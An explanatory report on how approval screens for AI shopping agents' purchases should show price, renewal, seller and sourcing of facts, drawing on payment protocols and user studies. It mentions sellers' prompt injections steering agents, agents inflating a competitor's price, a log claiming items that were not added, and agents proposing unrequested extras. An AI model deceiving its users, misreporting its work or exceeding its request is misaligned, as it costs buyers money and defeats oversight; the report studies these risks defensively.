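The approver needs to see the seller's legal name as well as the brand or website, since a familiar brand may belong to several companies and a fraudster can imitate a website. The legal name lets her check whether the firm already has an account with that company, or has decided not to deal with it.

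The screen should say whether the agent is buying directly from the seller, through a reseller or on a marketplace, so the approver knows who would owe her a refund. Buying on an EU marketplace can also affect her rights, because EU consumer rights don't apply to a purchase from a private individual. The Consumer Rights Directive therefore requires the marketplace to say whether a third-party seller is a trader.

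If the money goes to somebody other than the seller, the screen should name the payee too. An invoice from the usual software supplier with an unknown company as payee is a well-known sign of fraud, though there may be a good reason for a different payee, such as a marketplace that collects payments for its sellers. European payment rules already require the payer to see the payee along with the amount.

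### The request, the reason and the deadline

A proposal can have a fair price and reasonable terms and still not be what the user asked for. One of Hossain and colleagues' design principles is to quote the user's original restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. This is even more useful in a firm, where the approver may never have seen the request. If an employee wrote "find some options for the new team" and the agent proposes a purchase, the manager can see at once that the employee didn't ask the agent to buy anything.

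The agent should also say why it chose this deal. When a purchase in Khan and Habiba's prototype needs a person's decision, the customer receives the agent's reasons, the supporting and missing evidence, the alternatives it considered, and anything that has changed. A manager who sees the alternatives might notice that the agent rejected a cheaper product for lacking a feature her team doesn't need. Because the reasons are the agent's own account, the screen should label them that way and keep them apart from the price and terms.

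An agent may also choose a product because its provider earns a commission. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the agent would have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, and any conflict of interest with the merchant. According to William Fry, it would then need the consumer's confirmation even if she had chosen to let it buy without asking. Khan and colleagues propose that sponsorship may affect the ranking of products that meet the customer's requirements, but may not promote a product that fails them.

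Finally, the screen should give the date and time when the offer ends, so that the approver doesn't set a request aside until Monday when the price expires on Friday. A precise deadline is also less likely to rush her than a claim like "only a few left", which the Digital Fairness Act would ban if it were false.

### What does Link ask for?

Stripe's Link requires much less information than this. When an agent asks to spend money, it must give the amount and a description of at least 100 characters, which the customer reads when deciding whether to approve. Stripe tells developers to name the item, the seller and the reason for the purchase in the description.

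To request a virtual card, the agent must also supply the seller's name and web page. For the two other kinds of payment credential, Link identifies the seller. Separate lines for items, tax, shipping, discounts and fees are optional. There is no dedicated field for contract terms such as duration or renewal, so the agent can include them only in the description or in the text attached to an item.

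| Information | Link's request | EU list for the moment before an order |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Required | Required, with tax and other charges |
| Individual items | Optional | Main characteristics required |
| Cost over the full term | No field | Cost per billing period required |
| Duration and renewal | No field | Required |
| Seller's name | Required for virtual cards, otherwise found by Link | Not on the list |
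| Refund terms | No field | Not on the list |
| Reason for the purchase | Part of the description | Not on the list |

A description can meet the length requirement and still omit basic facts about the purchase. One of Stripe's code samples requests $35 for a subscription, but the description leaves out the product's name, the seller, and whether the $35 covers a month or a year. This is only a sample for programmers, but a real request with equally little information would also meet the documented requirements.

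An agent buying the software seats could truthfully ask Link for $1,000 to cover the first monthly payment on planning software for a team of 25, without mentioning the $12,000 contract. If a firm wants its manager to approve the contract as well as the payment, the screen needs to show both.

### The approval screen for the 25 seats

With an invented supplier and invented dates, the full screen could look like this:

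| Approve this software contract? | |
|---|---|
| **You commit the firm to** | **US$12,000** over 12 months. Exact total, with no tax or fees to add. |
| **If nobody cancels** | Renews on 1 January 2028 for 12 months at up to 7% more. The second year costs up to US$12,840, for a total of up to **US$24,840**. |
| **Cancel renewal by** | 2 December 2027, by email to the supplier |
| **What you get** | 25 seats of Fernhill Planner, standard plan, at US$40 per seat per month. No extras. |
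| **Payments** | US$1,000 a month by card, starting on 1 January 2027 |
| **Leaving early** | No refund. The firm still owes the remaining months. |
| **Delivery** | Accounts open on 1 January 2027. No substitutions. |
| **Seller** | Fernhill Software Inc., directly from its own website. The same company receives the payments. |
| **Original request** | "Get planning software for the new team. 25 people, no more than $45 each a month." |
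| **Agent's reason** | Cheapest of three products with a shared calendar. The closest alternative costs US$44 and has a three-year contract. No commission. |
| **Offer ends** | 18 December 2026, 5 p.m. New York time |
| **Not found in the terms** | Any compensation if the service stops working |
| **Your choice** | Approve US$12,000 commitment / Reject / Ask for changes |

The manager could follow links to the full contract, the late-payment charges and the agent's comparison of the three products. Each term on the screen would link to the clause it comes from.

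The screen displays $12,000 most prominently because the firm has to pay that whatever happens. The $24,840 comes second, with its condition stated, because the firm can still avoid the second year. Showing only the higher figure would exaggerate the commitment, while omitting it would make the renewal look less important than it is.

The calculation covers only one renewal, but the contract may renew again. On the same terms, the third year could cost $13,738.80, or about $45.80 per seat per month. That is more than the employee's limit of $45, although the original offer was well within it. The manager doesn't need this figure on the first screen as long as she has the cancellation date.

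The approval button repeats the amount so that a manager who taps "Approve US$12,000 commitment" is less likely to think she is only allowing the agent to continue its search. EU law requires a clear label on an order button for the same reason. The option to ask for changes is useful when the deal is nearly right but she might want 20 seats, or the same price without automatic renewal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar choice of "approve", "reject" and "modify" for agents' actions in general.

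### What can go behind a link?

Thirteen rows are a lot to read on a phone. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 38.6 seconds with the original instructions and full log. People also found the fuller version more demanding and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate actions (87.5% instead of 91.7%). A longer screen therefore takes more of the approver's time and may lead her to reject some good deals.

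Arranging the facts differently may reduce this drawback. A fourth group in the experiment saw the same facts as the log group, but with a single statement of what the action would do, linked to the events behind it. The median time fell to 33.2 seconds, and the share of unsafe actions approved fell from 32.5% to 24.2%. The drop in unsafe approvals could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from almost 20 percentage points fewer to about 4 points more. Still, it makes sense for the screen to multiply 25 seats by $40 by 12 months so the manager doesn't have to.

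A single statement can also leave out too much. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of the 30 unsafe actions. A software price could be similarly complicated, for example if a discount ends after three months and the price then depends on how many people log in. A one-line total would hide these assumptions, so the screen should also show the calculation.

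Goodwin describes the same trade-off for contract terms. Making the user review and accept all the terms before each purchase would reduce the risk of a dispute but make the product less attractive. The firm suggests that providers analyse the merchant's terms and alert the user to unfavourable ones. Under this approach, a 90-day notice period would go on the first screen, while a clause about which state's courts hear disputes could usually stay behind a link.

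A reasonable rule is to put a fact on the first screen if it could change the approver's decision or cost her money later. The price, renewal terms, cancellation date and seller nearly always qualify. The agent's reasoning can be summarized, with the details behind a link. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the reasoning in an expandable panel and uses green, yellow or red to show how easily the user could undo the action. A red mark would help warn the approver about a non-refundable ticket, but the screen for a subscription would still need to show the cancellation date.

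Small purchases need far fewer fields. For a $60 grocery order, the household might see the total, the shop, the delivery time and any substitutions, with the full basket behind a link. A single line, "One-off purchase, no renewal", could replace the contract terms. If the agent can't confirm that, the line should read "Renewal terms not found", because a blank could mean either.

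## Where do the facts on the screen come from?

An approval screen can have every row in the Fernhill example and still mislead the manager if the agent filled them in wrongly. Suppose Fernhill tells customers on its FAQ page that they can "cancel any time". This applies only to the monthly plan, but the agent misses that and repeats the promise in its request for the 12-month contract. The manager sees a clear statement beside a correct price and has no reason to doubt it.

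A dishonest seller could cause the same mistake on purpose with a prompt injection. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, nobody can yet reliably prevent these attacks, so designers have to treat every agent as a potential attacker.

Shuttle's *Consent-Based AI Payments* (2026), a blog post by a payments company, adds that an agent that writes the request also chooses what to leave out, how to describe the deal and when to ask. The post offers no data and goes too far in claiming that every agent payment system works this way. But the concern about omissions is sound, because an approver can question a doubtful line on the screen much more easily than a missing one.

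### Which source is best for each fact?

The obvious remedy is to get each fact from somebody in a position to know it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) lists what each kind of evidence about an offer can show. The agent's own record shows only that the agent reports having seen a term. A seller's signature shows that the seller committed to the term, but not that it will honor it. A payment processor's record shows the amount, the seller, the time and whether the payment went through. That record comes too late for the approver, but a wallet provider or card network may know who holds an account before any money moves.

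For the software seats, the facts could come from these sources:

| Fact | What can go wrong if the agent supplies it | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Price and number of seats | The agent misreads a "from $40" offer | A checkout signed by the supplier |
| Renewal and notice period | It quotes the terms of another plan | The same signed checkout, if it includes the terms |
| Total and cancellation date | It makes an arithmetic mistake | Ordinary code that works from the signed figures |
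| Seller and payee | It copies a false name from an imitation website | The wallet's or card network's record of the account |
| Maximum charge | It forgets the tax | A limit that the wallet enforces |
| Original request | It turns "find some options" into "buy" | The firm's own message system |
| Reason for the choice | It gives a reason that isn't the real one | None, because only the agent can give it |

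### A screen that no language model runs

AP2 combines a signed checkout with a trusted surface. The agent still assembles the request, but it must include the seller's signed file, and changing the notice period in that file would invalidate the signature.

Under AP2, the trusted surface may not pass any of its processing to a language model. It therefore can't use one to turn ten pages of terms into five plain sentences, even though that would help a busy manager a great deal. The agent could write the summary instead, as long as the screen presented it as the agent's own.

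Sellers don't have to follow the same rule. AP2 lets a merchant use a language model to deal with buyers, so the merchant's agent might put the wrong price in a checkout, and the signature would still be valid.

AP2 suggests that the trusted surface could be a part of the agent's own app that uses ordinary code, a separate wallet or bank app, or a browser or phone operating system. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent provider that runs the surface itself must keep its signing key out of the agent's reach. Merchants and wallets then have to decide whether to trust each such provider. They have fewer companies to assess when an outside wallet runs the surface, because one wallet can serve many agents.

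Shuttle proposes the tougher requirement that whoever generates the approval request must not benefit from approval. Taken literally, this would also disqualify most wallets and payment processors, since they generally earn money when a purchase goes through. It seems more realistic to require that the company running the screen can't change the seller's figures undetected.

The arrangement can be simpler when a person is present to approve the exact deal. AP2 notes that the merchant and the trusted surface can then often communicate directly, as in ordinary online shopping. The agent finds the software, and the manager gets the figures straight from the supplier. If the supplier's checkout includes the notice period, she would learn that she can't cancel at any time.

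The screen may not show all the terms a buyer needs. In AP2's sample checkout for a pair of $199 sneakers, the return policy is "30-day returns". The buyer learns the deadline, but not who pays for return shipping or whether she will get a refund or store credit. A supplier could describe a software contract just as briefly.

The software that checks a signature must also identify the signer. Under UCP, a business publishes its public keys in a profile at a fixed address on its own website, so a valid signature links the checkout to that website. But a fraudster can publish a key on a lookalike website, and checkouts signed with that key will pass the same test.

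### Who names the seller on Link?

A wallet can run its own approval screen and still depend on the agent for most of what appears there. Link's customers approve purchases on Link's website or in its app, so the agent writes the request but doesn't control the layout.

The agent names the seller when it requests a virtual card. For its two kinds of token, Link identifies the seller from an identifier that the agent passes on. For a Link Pay Token, for example, Stripe's instructions tell the agent to copy the seller's account number from the checkout page. The agent might copy the number from a fraudulent page, but Link then looks up whose account it is.

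A manager could therefore see "Fernhill Software" on two requests, once because the agent wrote it and once because Link looked it up. If the agent is on an imitation of Fernhill's website, only the looked-up name is likely to reveal the problem. She can't tell the two apart unless the screen shows where each name came from.

The agent also supplies the amount, but Link enforces it. The figure is therefore a useful limit on the payment even when it describes the deal poorly, as with the $1,000 request for the first month of the $12,000 contract.

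### When the browser draws the payment window

Secure Payment Confirmation is a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. It lets a web page have the browser open a window where the user confirms a payment. The browser draws this window itself and shows the payee, the amount, and the card or account to be charged. The user confirms with a fingerprint or something similar, and her device signs those details so that the bank can check them. An agent that operates the browser may be able to click buttons on the page, but it can't supply her fingerprint.

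The browser gets the payee and the amount from the web page and can't verify them. If the page supplies a false payee, the browser will display it. The bank can catch this by comparing what the user signed with the payment request it received.

The window has no field for contract terms either. For the software seats, it would show Fernhill, $1,000 and the firm's card, which is enough to confirm the first payment. The manager would need another screen to see the renewal clause.

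### When approvers see one thing and sign another

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to sign the transaction that made the theft possible. Their screens showed a routine transfer, but what they signed gave the thieves control of the funds.

The theft didn't involve shopping agents, but an approval screen for an agent's purchase could fail the same way. The system that collects the signature should build its display from the exact document the approver is about to sign. Adding approvers doesn't help much if they all rely on the same false display. For a very large commitment, at least one approver should confirm the payee and amount on a separate device, or by calling the supplier on a number the firm already has.

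One of AP2's examples shows how the confirmation screen could differ from the mandates the user signs. The agent sends the user's wallet the mandates and some text for the screen. The purchase is a rabbit for $150, and the price appears in both the text and the mandates. If an agent wrote $150 in the text and $1,500 in the mandates, a wallet that simply displayed the text would show the wrong price.

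AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for showing what is in the mandates, so a carefully designed wallet would compare the two prices or ignore the agent's text. The user's signature also covers that text, so an investigator could find the discrepancy later, but by then the user would already have approved paying $1,500 for the rabbit.

### How much evidence do sellers provide?

A trusted surface can show a signed checkout only if the merchant produces one. In September and October 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined what merchants' websites offer agents by setting a specific shopping task for each merchant and checking whether the merchant's own pages had enough information to settle every condition of the task.

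One study examined four large merchants: an airline, a resort, a hotel, and a subscription service that ships hardware. Each task had seven conditions, including the total price, the cancellation or return terms, and the seller's identity. None of the four websites made all seven clear. The resort gave a nightly rate without explaining whether it included tax. The airline promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours on one policy page but stated on another that part of the fare was not refundable, so an agent could quote either page accurately and still mislead its user.

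Even for the conditions that the websites did settle, the only evidence was the agent's own record of the page. The researchers found no signed offer on any of the four sites, but they stopped before checkout, and a merchant might have provided one later.

For a larger sample of 330 merchants, nearly all retailers, the researchers used a program with fixed rules instead of a human or AI judge. The task was to buy one item for delivery to a New York address. The program could work out the full price at only 18 merchants, about 5%. At 178 it could not, usually because the pages didn't give the tax. At the other 134, it couldn't find or read the right page, or couldn't reach a verdict.

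The figure of 18 is probably too low. An AI model checked 192 of the program's verdicts on contract terms and agreed with only 62%. Most of the errors were terms on the page that the program had missed. Many American shops also calculate tax only once they have the delivery address, so an agent that continues to the checkout may well find an exact total.

The researchers also tested access to 555 websites, chosen because two payment processors had publicly named their owners as clients. They used two automated visitors that openly identified themselves, and at 105 of the websites (19%) neither could read the home page. An agent that cannot read a seller's website might fill in the approval screen from a comparison website, and the approver should know if it has. Of the 429 websites that the researchers could check for a UCP profile, where a seller using that protocol would list its signing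 keys, only 28 published one.

This evidence is early and comes from Evolutionairy AI, a company with a commercial interest in assessing merchants. Each of the four detailed assessments rests on a single visit, and the AI assistant that did the rating had also helped write the rules. Still, for now a manager should assume that most of the terms on her screen come from the agent's reading of a web page.

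### What a seller's signature can't show

Suppose Fernhill signs a complete checkout and a trusted surface displays it faithfully. The manager knows what Fernhill is offering, but not whether it is what the employee wanted. Every figure on the checkout could be correct even if the agent chose a product for planning staff shifts when the team needs one for planning projects. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues draw the same distinction between a signed cart and one that matches the person's request.

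AP2's designers accept that a prompt injection may lead an agent to choose a bad product. They rely on the seller's signature to keep the offer intact and on limits the user set in advance to contain the loss. A manager who approves one exact deal may not have set any limits, so she has to compare the offer with the request herself. The screen should therefore show the request taken directly from the firm's messages. If the agent has misunderstood the employee, its summary of the request will probably repeat the mistake.

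### Should the screen label its sources?

The approver should be able to see which facts rest only on the agent's word. A label on each of the thirteen rows in the Fernhill example would make a long screen even harder to read, but the screen could group the facts under a few headings instead:

| Heading | Facts under it |
|---|---|
| Signed by Fernhill Software Inc. | Seats, price, duration, renewal and notice period, with the $12,000 total calculated from them |
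| Checked by your wallet | The company receiving the payment and the most it can charge |
| From your firm's messages | The employee's original request |
| The agent's account, not checked | Its reasons, the alternatives, and any terms it found on an unsigned page |

The earlier rule for deciding when to ask can also give a rough estimate of whether the headings are worth including. If they take five more seconds to read, they cost about 4 cents of the manager's time at $30 an hour. Suppose again that the agent gets 2% of purchases wrong and that a mistake would lose the full $12,000. Each percentage point the headings add to the manager's chance of catching an error then saves $2.40 on average, so they are worthwhile even if they help only slightly. For a grocery order on which a mistake would cost $20, they would have to add about ten points to break even, so a small order could do without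 them.

Labels could also make people too trusting. Browsers used to display a padlock to show that a connection was encrypted, and many users took it to mean that the website was honest. A manager might similarly take "Signed by Fernhill" to mean that somebody has vetted the contract. A heading such as "Fernhill's terms, unchanged by the agent" would imply less.

The headings would also need to mean the same thing in every wallet, which is a reason to define them in a common standard. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, warns that without one, payment protocols will represent consent in different ways. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the alliance for standardisation.

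Until sellers sign more of their offers, nearly everything would go under the agent's heading, and approvers might soon stop noticing it. A wallet could instead put one sentence at the top, such as "The agent supplied these details, and nobody has checked them", and mark only the few facts with a better source. Researchers could compare this version with the grouped headings and with no labels by planting errors in the agent's text and measuring how many people catch them, how long they take and how many good deals they reject.

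## Do people notice when a proposal is wrong?

Banks faced this problem long before AI agents. For each online transfer, some text the customer the amount, the destination account and a code that she types in to authorise it. If malware on her computer has changed the account number, the message shows the changed number, so a customer who reads it carefully can stop the theft.

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, simulated attacks of this kind. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when five or more digits of the account number were different, and 61% of the time when only one was. The larger change is more realistic, because a thief would rarely have an account number just one digit away from the right one.

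The code didn't prevent these mistakes, because a customer can copy it without looking at the account number. Similarly, a manager can tap "approve" without reading the renewal clause.

The manager's task is harder than the bank customer's. The customer only had to check that the account number matched the one she wanted to pay. The manager has to judge whether a product and its terms suit the firm, usually without a correct version to compare them with. The banking experiment shows that people miss errors even in a simple comparison, but the 21% figure doesn't predict how many bad software contracts a manager would approve.

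### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Programmers approve a far larger share of AI agents' requests than shoppers do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex.

That may be right, but the approval rate can't show it, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong:

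| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals refused | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Sound proposals refused | 10 of 980 | 26 of 980 |
| Overall approval rate | 97.2% | 97.2% |

The useful measure is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer refuses. It should be reported alongside the share of sound proposals she approves, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every error.

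Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so people do push back on some requests. This rate is thirteen times the rate for commands, but the difference doesn't show how carefully users read each, because they may reject a plan in order to improve it.

Researchers usually plant errors to measure how often people catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

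The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A manager committing her firm to $12,000 has a stronger reason to read the request. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product change that replaces most permission requests with an automated check. Still, the testers missed so many dangerous commands that the 97% approval rate probably includes a good deal of careless clicking.

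A firm could run a similar test by occasionally sending its approvers a wrong proposal that the purchasing system will block even if they approve it. It would need more than a handful of these to estimate how often a manager catches errors. If she catches six out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

### Unrequested extras and misleading prices

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday shopping. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, the day's tasks required 11, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

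One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They allowed 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Twelve approved $12 travel insurance that nobody had asked for, and eleven approved a $25 airport lounge pass. Thirty let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

These participants refused about 60% of the unrequested actions, much better than Anthropic's testers did. Some of the approvals may not have been oversights, because a participant could have decided that insurance was a good idea. On the other hand, no real money was at stake, and each request stated the price plainly, whereas an extra hidden inside a larger total would be harder to spot.

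Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, compared people who did web tasks themselves with people who supervised an agent. Dark patterns are website designs that manipulate users, for example by adding an item to the basket. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Some of the results were:

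| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item added to the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Pre-ticked box for sharing information | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional account made to look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervised agents did better than people working alone on ten of the sixteen manipulations and worse on two. On the other four, everyone succeeded with or without an agent. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by nine percentage points.

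The supervisors caught the extra item in the cart every time, which resembles an unrequested add-on. Two thirds of them missed disguised information, which is closer to a renewal clause in the small print.

Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without recognising it. They stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms. They also tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. One participant accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then returned to the website and noticed that they might be too small. A manager could make the same mistake if the approval screen shows her only one product.

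Some errors are almost impossible to see on the screen. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. In a travel task, the agent inflated a competitor's price to make its preferred company look better. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 7.9% reported anything unusual, counting those who were unsure. They would have had to look up the competitor's price themselves to confirm any suspicion.

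Across all nine tasks, 8.6% of the people with the general warning noticed something. Before the experiment, 75.9% of all participants had said they often check an AI system's work. A firm therefore shouldn't rely on its approvers' own accounts of how carefully they read.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

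Fatigue could explain this drop, but so could differences between the people who saw the dangerous command early and those who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command would appear. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, the later results would look worse even if nobody had become tired.

Fatigue can also lead people to stop reviewing requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Among Claude Code users, 62% have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

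A shopper won't get hundreds of purchase requests in an afternoon, but an office manager who approves printer paper, coffee and taxi rides all week may start looking for an "always allow" button. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A wallet that offers a standing permission after the tenth approval in a row could therefore be responding to the user's fatigue.

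Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its work too little. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first request of the day. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to add extra items to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

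The bias is hardest to overcome when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or hidden defects. They were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects, partly because they ran only general checks. A declined card is a visible failure, but a manager who checks only that the total looks reasonable will miss a hidden defect such as a 90-day notice period where the firm expected 30.

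Experience can make people more or less careful. One of Li and colleagues' participants used to think AI needed double or triple checking but relaxed after things seemed to go well. People who had experienced AI errors, or thought they might have, noticed the manipulation in 9.5% of cases, compared with 5.0% for people who hadn't. Technical expertise didn't seem to help. With the general warning, technical professionals noticed the manipulation in 6.8% of cases and other participants in 9.6%.

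### Would fewer requests help?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent can become less safe by asking for approval more often, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. On this view, a coding agent that sends its reviewer 500 requests a day could be more dangerous than one that sends five.

Yan's experiment gives little support, over a short session, to the idea that people notice more wrong proposals when they have fewer to review. For a second group, a language model approved eight routine actions and left participants to decide the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This saved an average of 22 seconds over the session, but participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. Eighteen requests in a couple of minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out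 a benefit for someone who reviews purchases all day.

A third group of 35 participants set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, including spending money. For spending, 31 chose "ask", so they still had to review the purchases. Of those 31, 19 accepted the travel insurance and 19 accepted the lounge pass. Even if the other four participants had refused both, the approval rates would have been 54%, well above the first group's 35% and 32%.

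Perhaps people assumed that a request that came through their own rule had already been checked. Yan also assigned some later participants to this group without randomisation, so part of the difference could be due to who joined it. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how many unwanted purchases a person will stop.

Anthropic reduces the number of requests differently, by having an automated check block dangerous commands. The check stopped 89% of the commands in its experiment, while the testers stopped 13.6%. A similar check could stop an agent from paying an unknown company or ordering 250 seats instead of 25. It would be less reliable for deciding whether a team needs planning software at all, since the answer may depend on a conversation that isn't available to the agent or the check. Even for code, Anthropic recommends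 that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

### Highlighting the difference from the request

A screen can make errors easier to find by showing how the proposal differs from what the user asked for. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller screens reduced unsafe approvals but took longer to read. Even with the most helpful layout, which summarized the action's effect in one statement, people approved 7 of 40 actions that broke the instructions in a way visible in the request.

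Participants also refused more sound actions with that layout, approving 103 of 120, compared with 110 of 120 with the short description. Most real proposals are sound, so even a small drop in approval can hold up many good purchases. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, the experiment's rates imply that the fuller layout would stop about six more bad purchases and hold up about 57 more good ones.

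In practice, people would probably block fewer good purchases. Half of the actions in the experiment broke the instructions, which may have made people unusually suspicious. A refusal is also often easy to reverse, since the agent can explain the problem and ask again, whereas the firm may be unable to get out of a bad contract.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants judged 77.1% of the agent's answers correctly with the checklist and 72.9% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the checklist, they found errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, rating their confidence at an average of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

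The checklist marks followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent had wrongly considered it complete. These tasks were research questions, not purchases, but an approval screen could have the same problem. A green tick beside "within budget" should come from ordinary code that compares the full $12,000 with the budget.

A warning that interrupts the user may help more. In a study by Li and colleagues, 8.6% of people noticed a problem with the general warning, 20.0% with a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and 25.0% with an alert that they had to acknowledge when the output was suspicious. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact gains are doubtful.

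The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. Detection rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task with the inflated price. For a purchase, the alert should therefore include something the approver can check quickly, such as a link to the competitor's current price. A wallet would also need to show alerts only for proposals that look suspicious, or people would soon learn to dismiss them.

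### Typing a value, waiting and asking a second person

Another approach is to require an action that the approver can't complete without reading. *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (2016), a research talk, proposes that bank customers transfer the details of a transaction by hand. It cites AlZomai and colleagues' 21% figure as a reason to consider simple visual comparison insecure.

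An approval screen for the 25 seats could ask the manager to type the total the firm is committing to. If she types $1,000, she has mistaken the first monthly payment for the whole contract, and the screen can show her the difference. This works only if she has to find the right figure among several, because copying a number from just above the box is no better than copying the bank's code. If this takes ten seconds, it costs about 8 cents of her time at $30 an hour, which is trivial for a $12,000 contract, though the extra step would irritate someone buying lunch.

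Hossain, Li and Yan's experiments didn't test a delay for large sums or a second approver, so their results can only suggest how either would work. A delay is most useful if the approver uses the time to check the purchase, such as by calling the supplier or reading the contract when she is less busy. If she approved the purchase on Monday without reading it, holding the order until Tuesday won't by itself reveal the mistake. A day's wait for the software seats would probably do little harm unless the request arrived just before the offer expired.

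If each action needed independent approval from two people like those in the first group, a rough estimate from Yan's figures is that both would approve about 20% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% for one person. The second review would add about eight seconds per action, plus the time spent waiting for the second person to respond. The benefit would be smaller if each relied on the other to read carefully.

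A second approver also adds little when most people would make the same mistake. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the first group approved the unrequested call to the airport, so two independent reviewers would both approve it 78% of the time. For the 25 seats, it would make more sense for the two people to check different things. The team leader could check whether the software does what the team needs, and someone in finance could check the renewal terms and the company receiving the money.

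## How should the approver and the approval be recorded?

Suppose the Fernhill contract renews on 1 January 2028 at $1,070 a month. The manager who approved it has left the firm, and her successor wants to know whether anyone agreed to the renewal. The card statement shows only the supplier's name and the amount. The bank may not be able to help either, because merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026).

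A good record lets an outsider, such as an auditor or a court, answer several questions without relying on anybody's memory:

| Question | Why the answer could matter |
|---|---|
| Who approved the deal? | The manager says it was her deputy |
| By what authority? | Her approval limit may have been below $12,000 |
| What exactly did she see? | The screen may have left out the renewal |
| When did she approve? | The supplier may have changed its terms that afternoon |
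| On which device? | Somebody may have stolen her phone |
| For which agent? | The firm may run several, one of them faulty |
| What followed? | The approval may never have led to an order |

The agent shouldn't write this record itself, because it could repeat its own mistakes or, under an attacker's control, invent an approval.

### What does AP2 record?

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, now at version 0.2, divides a purchase among five roles:

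| Role | In the example | Contribution to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The firm's purchasing agent | Puts the mandates together and passes them on |
| Merchant | Fernhill | Signs the checkout and a receipt for the order |
| Trusted surface | The approval screen | Shows the deal and signs the mandates once the manager approves |
| Credential provider | The firm's wallet | Checks the payment mandate and releases a card token |
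| Merchant payment processor | Fernhill's payment company | Checks the token and signs a receipt for the payment |

One company may provide the agent, the approval screen and the wallet. The buyer's side of the record then depends heavily on that company's honesty.

The record begins with the checkout that Fernhill signs. AP2's checkout mandate contains the signed checkout and its hash. The payment mandate uses the same hash as its transaction ID and adds the payee, the amount and the card. If a thief used a stolen payment mandate for a different order, the hashes wouldn't match.

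The new manager couldn't answer his question from the payment mandate alone, because it might show only the first $1,000 payment. He would also need the checkout mandate, which would show the renewal only if Fernhill had included it in its checkout.

Fernhill must respond to the checkout mandate with a signed receipt, whether it accepts or rejects the order. The receipt gives the result, the time, the hash of the mandate and, for a successful order, an order number. The payment processor signs a similar receipt with a payment number. Neither receipt shows whether Fernhill opened the 25 accounts, so the firm has to record delivery itself.

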